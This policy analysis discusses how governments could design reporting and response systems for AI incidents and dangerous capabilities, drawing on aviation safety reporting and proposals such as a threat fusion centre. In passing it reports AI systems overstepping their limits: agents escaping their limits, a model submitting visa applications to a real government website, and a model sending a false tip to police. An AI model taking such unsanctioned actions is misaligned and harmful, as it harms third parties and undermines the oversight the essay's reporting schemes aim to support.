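- NASA can hide one pilot among thousands, but officials could often identify one of a handful of frontier developers from the test results alone.
- A pilot's report is mostly useful for preventing the next mistake by someone else. A capability report may require action against the very model it describes.
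- Radar, air traffic controllers and wreckage can expose what a pilot leaves out. A developer may be the only one who knows what an unreleased model can do.
- A pilot reports his or her own mistake, whereas the Amazon researchers reported a weakness in another company's product.

The government therefore cannot promise a developer that a report will never lead to a restriction. It can promise not to fine a company for what it reports promptly, which is similar to aviation's immunity. It can also promise to restrict a model only as far as the danger requires. That is closer to the rules for grounding an aircraft, which are meant to prevent a crash even if the manufacturer has done nothing wrong.

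Companies protected from regulators would still face other risks. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a frank report can also help "a plaintiff, regulator, or prosecutor". Congress could limit the use of reports in private lawsuits, but it should not protect the underlying facts. Otherwise, a company could report a problem simply to keep victims from proving it.

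Aviation combines voluntary reports with a requirement that operators notify investigators of accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries and treats mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate parts of a design. A proposal described in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would similarly require reports of deaths and other grave events but keep reports of near misses voluntary. A dangerous capability fits neither category well, because nothing has gone wrong yet but the possible harm is too serious to leave reporting to a company's goodwill. Reporting it should probably be mandatory, with the same legal protection that voluntary reports receive.

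Companies kept disclosing problems after the June suspension. In September, OpenAI published six more incidents and a framework for reporting them (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website. These cases involved the companies' own mistakes, which outsiders might have discovered anyway. The cryptography findings are more encouraging because they were discoveries about capabilities, and developers took them to officials. These disclosures don't show how many other findings companies kept to themselves.

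The US government is now using the same task force to ask companies for candour and to threaten them with punishment. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force. He wants it to be "the cop on the beat" but also wants "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The Force's leaders have warned companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification", according to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. One of those leaders runs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. The Justice Department has also created a task force that organises criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main contact with the Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence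 Task Force*.

Hoefer describes a case in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July and the company did not detect it until late September. Punishing a company for hiding an incident is reasonable, but the officials who receive reports should have written limits on what they can pass to prosecutors. Aviation made such limits credible by giving the reports to a different agency.

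### Attention

Governments tend to build institutions for the emergency they have just had. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues that the US response to Mythos focused too narrowly on cyberattacks, and she expects a comparable shock in biology. She previously directed the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction.

Her argument is based on differences between the two dangers. Cyberattacks are common, so companies and officials have plenty of examples and established ways to share them. Biological attacks are rare, and government and AI developers have no similar channels for them. Much of what officials know about who might attempt a biological attack is highly classified. A company can therefore see that its model is good at virology without knowing whether the model provides the help that a real group of attackers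 lacks.

Hersman cites a study in which leading models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, though she notes that it measured knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon. Horizon acknowledges that many people doubt a biological equivalent of Mythos is close, but the defences would take years to build.

A single body that covers every possible danger may know too little about each one. Wasil, in *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, draws on the White House pandemic office, which Congress created to prepare for all biological threats, clarify agencies' roles, run drills and advise the president. He points out that AI dangers are more varied than pandemics, which all involve biological agents. A shared core team could handle tasks that hardly differ between dangers, such as receiving reports, arranging clearances and informing Congress, while separate teams handle cyber, biology and loss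 of control.

The newest US arrangements repeat the problem in another form. After incidents in which AI agents escaped their limits, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance in October with a channel for reporting such events and near misses. Hoefer explains that the guidance covers agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take. If a developer asks a model to design a virus in a test and it succeeds, the model has followed its instructions, so the event is neither an incident nor a near miss. A report of a biological capability could therefore fall outside both this guidance, which was designed in response to the escapes, and a system designed after Mythos to detect cyber abilities.

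### What the main proposals add

Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, a permanent office where officials and company staff with security clearances would share classified information. Officials would tell companies how hostile groups try to obtain weapons, which would help developers design tests and safeguards. Companies would report suspicious use of their models. She would give priority to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

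The centre would fill a gap by passing intelligence from government to companies, since ordinary capability reports mostly carry information the other way. The main difficulty is deciding which companies to admit. Companies whose staff can see the intelligence will build better safeguards than those whose staff cannot, but a developer of open-weight models could learn about threats and still have few ways to limit who uses its models. The centre would also need strict rules on what companies may report about their customers.

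CNAS describes three capacities that governments need: noticing new abilities and risks, changing policy quickly, and containing incidents. Its proposal is the only one of these that explicitly links fast and slow work, with lessons from an emergency meant to inform the next rule. CNAS recommends a review after each incident and regular reports to Congress. But it assumes that agencies will have time to learn those lessons, and they will only if some staff are kept from working on the next emergency.

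*AI Emergency Preparedness*, by Wasil and colleagues, also proposes regular interviews with developers' employees and a hotline answered by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. In one of its scenarios, employees worry about a dangerous model but do not know whom to call or whether anyone would take them seriously. Interviews might reveal concerns that a company's official report leaves out. They would work only if employees could speak without their managers present and had legal protection. Officials would also have to check what they hear, since one employee may know only some of the facts.

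| Proposal | Main addition | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hersman's fusion centre | Classified information for developers | Rules on membership and customers' privacy |
| CNAS's three capacities | A path from emergency lessons to new policy | Staff with time to follow it |
| Interviews by Wasil and colleagues | Information from individual employees | Whistleblower protection |
| Super Intelligence Force | Senior officials who can give agencies orders | A legal basis that outlasts the president |

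The Super Intelligence Force is the only one of the four that exists, and it is temporary. It adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, which began a 120-day period ending on 12 February 2027. Its report to the president is supposed to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of overregulation. According to the Hindustan Times, the charter also directs the force to consider whether the law should require developers to report breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards.

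The Force quickly divided its work among three committees, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, leads the committee on reporting and response; Scott Kupor, who heads the Office of Personnel Management, leads the one on critical infrastructure; and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, leads the one on law enforcement. Michael has to design a system for developers to give "early warnings" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and "other issues". Dangerous capabilities presumably count as other issues, but the system would be more useful if it covered them explicitly. The president's science advisers are preparing a separate study that includes biosecurity, which partly addresses Hersman's concern.

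According to Stan, the members did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting. On 3 December, companies agreed to dates for audits and internal standards. These cover only the companies' own controls, so the most important parts of the Force's mandate, the reporting system and the recommendations on legal duties, were still to come.

Officials can test such arrangements before they need them. CISA ran two tabletop exercises on AI in 2024, in which participants talked through an invented emergency. The first, in June, included more than 50 experts from government and industry, and the second was in September. CISA used the results to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies should share information about AI security incidents. The exercises are useful practice for the first hours of an incident, but they do not test how officials would handle a capability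 that nobody has misused, or how they would pass the evidence to the people writing a law.

A harder exercise would start on day 40 of a cyber restriction, with a report that another company's model can help design a biological virus. Participants would have to find a virologist with a security clearance, decide which testers to move and give Congress useful information. Organisers could measure how many hours pass before a qualified person reads the report, and count how many people the plan assigns to both responses at the same time.
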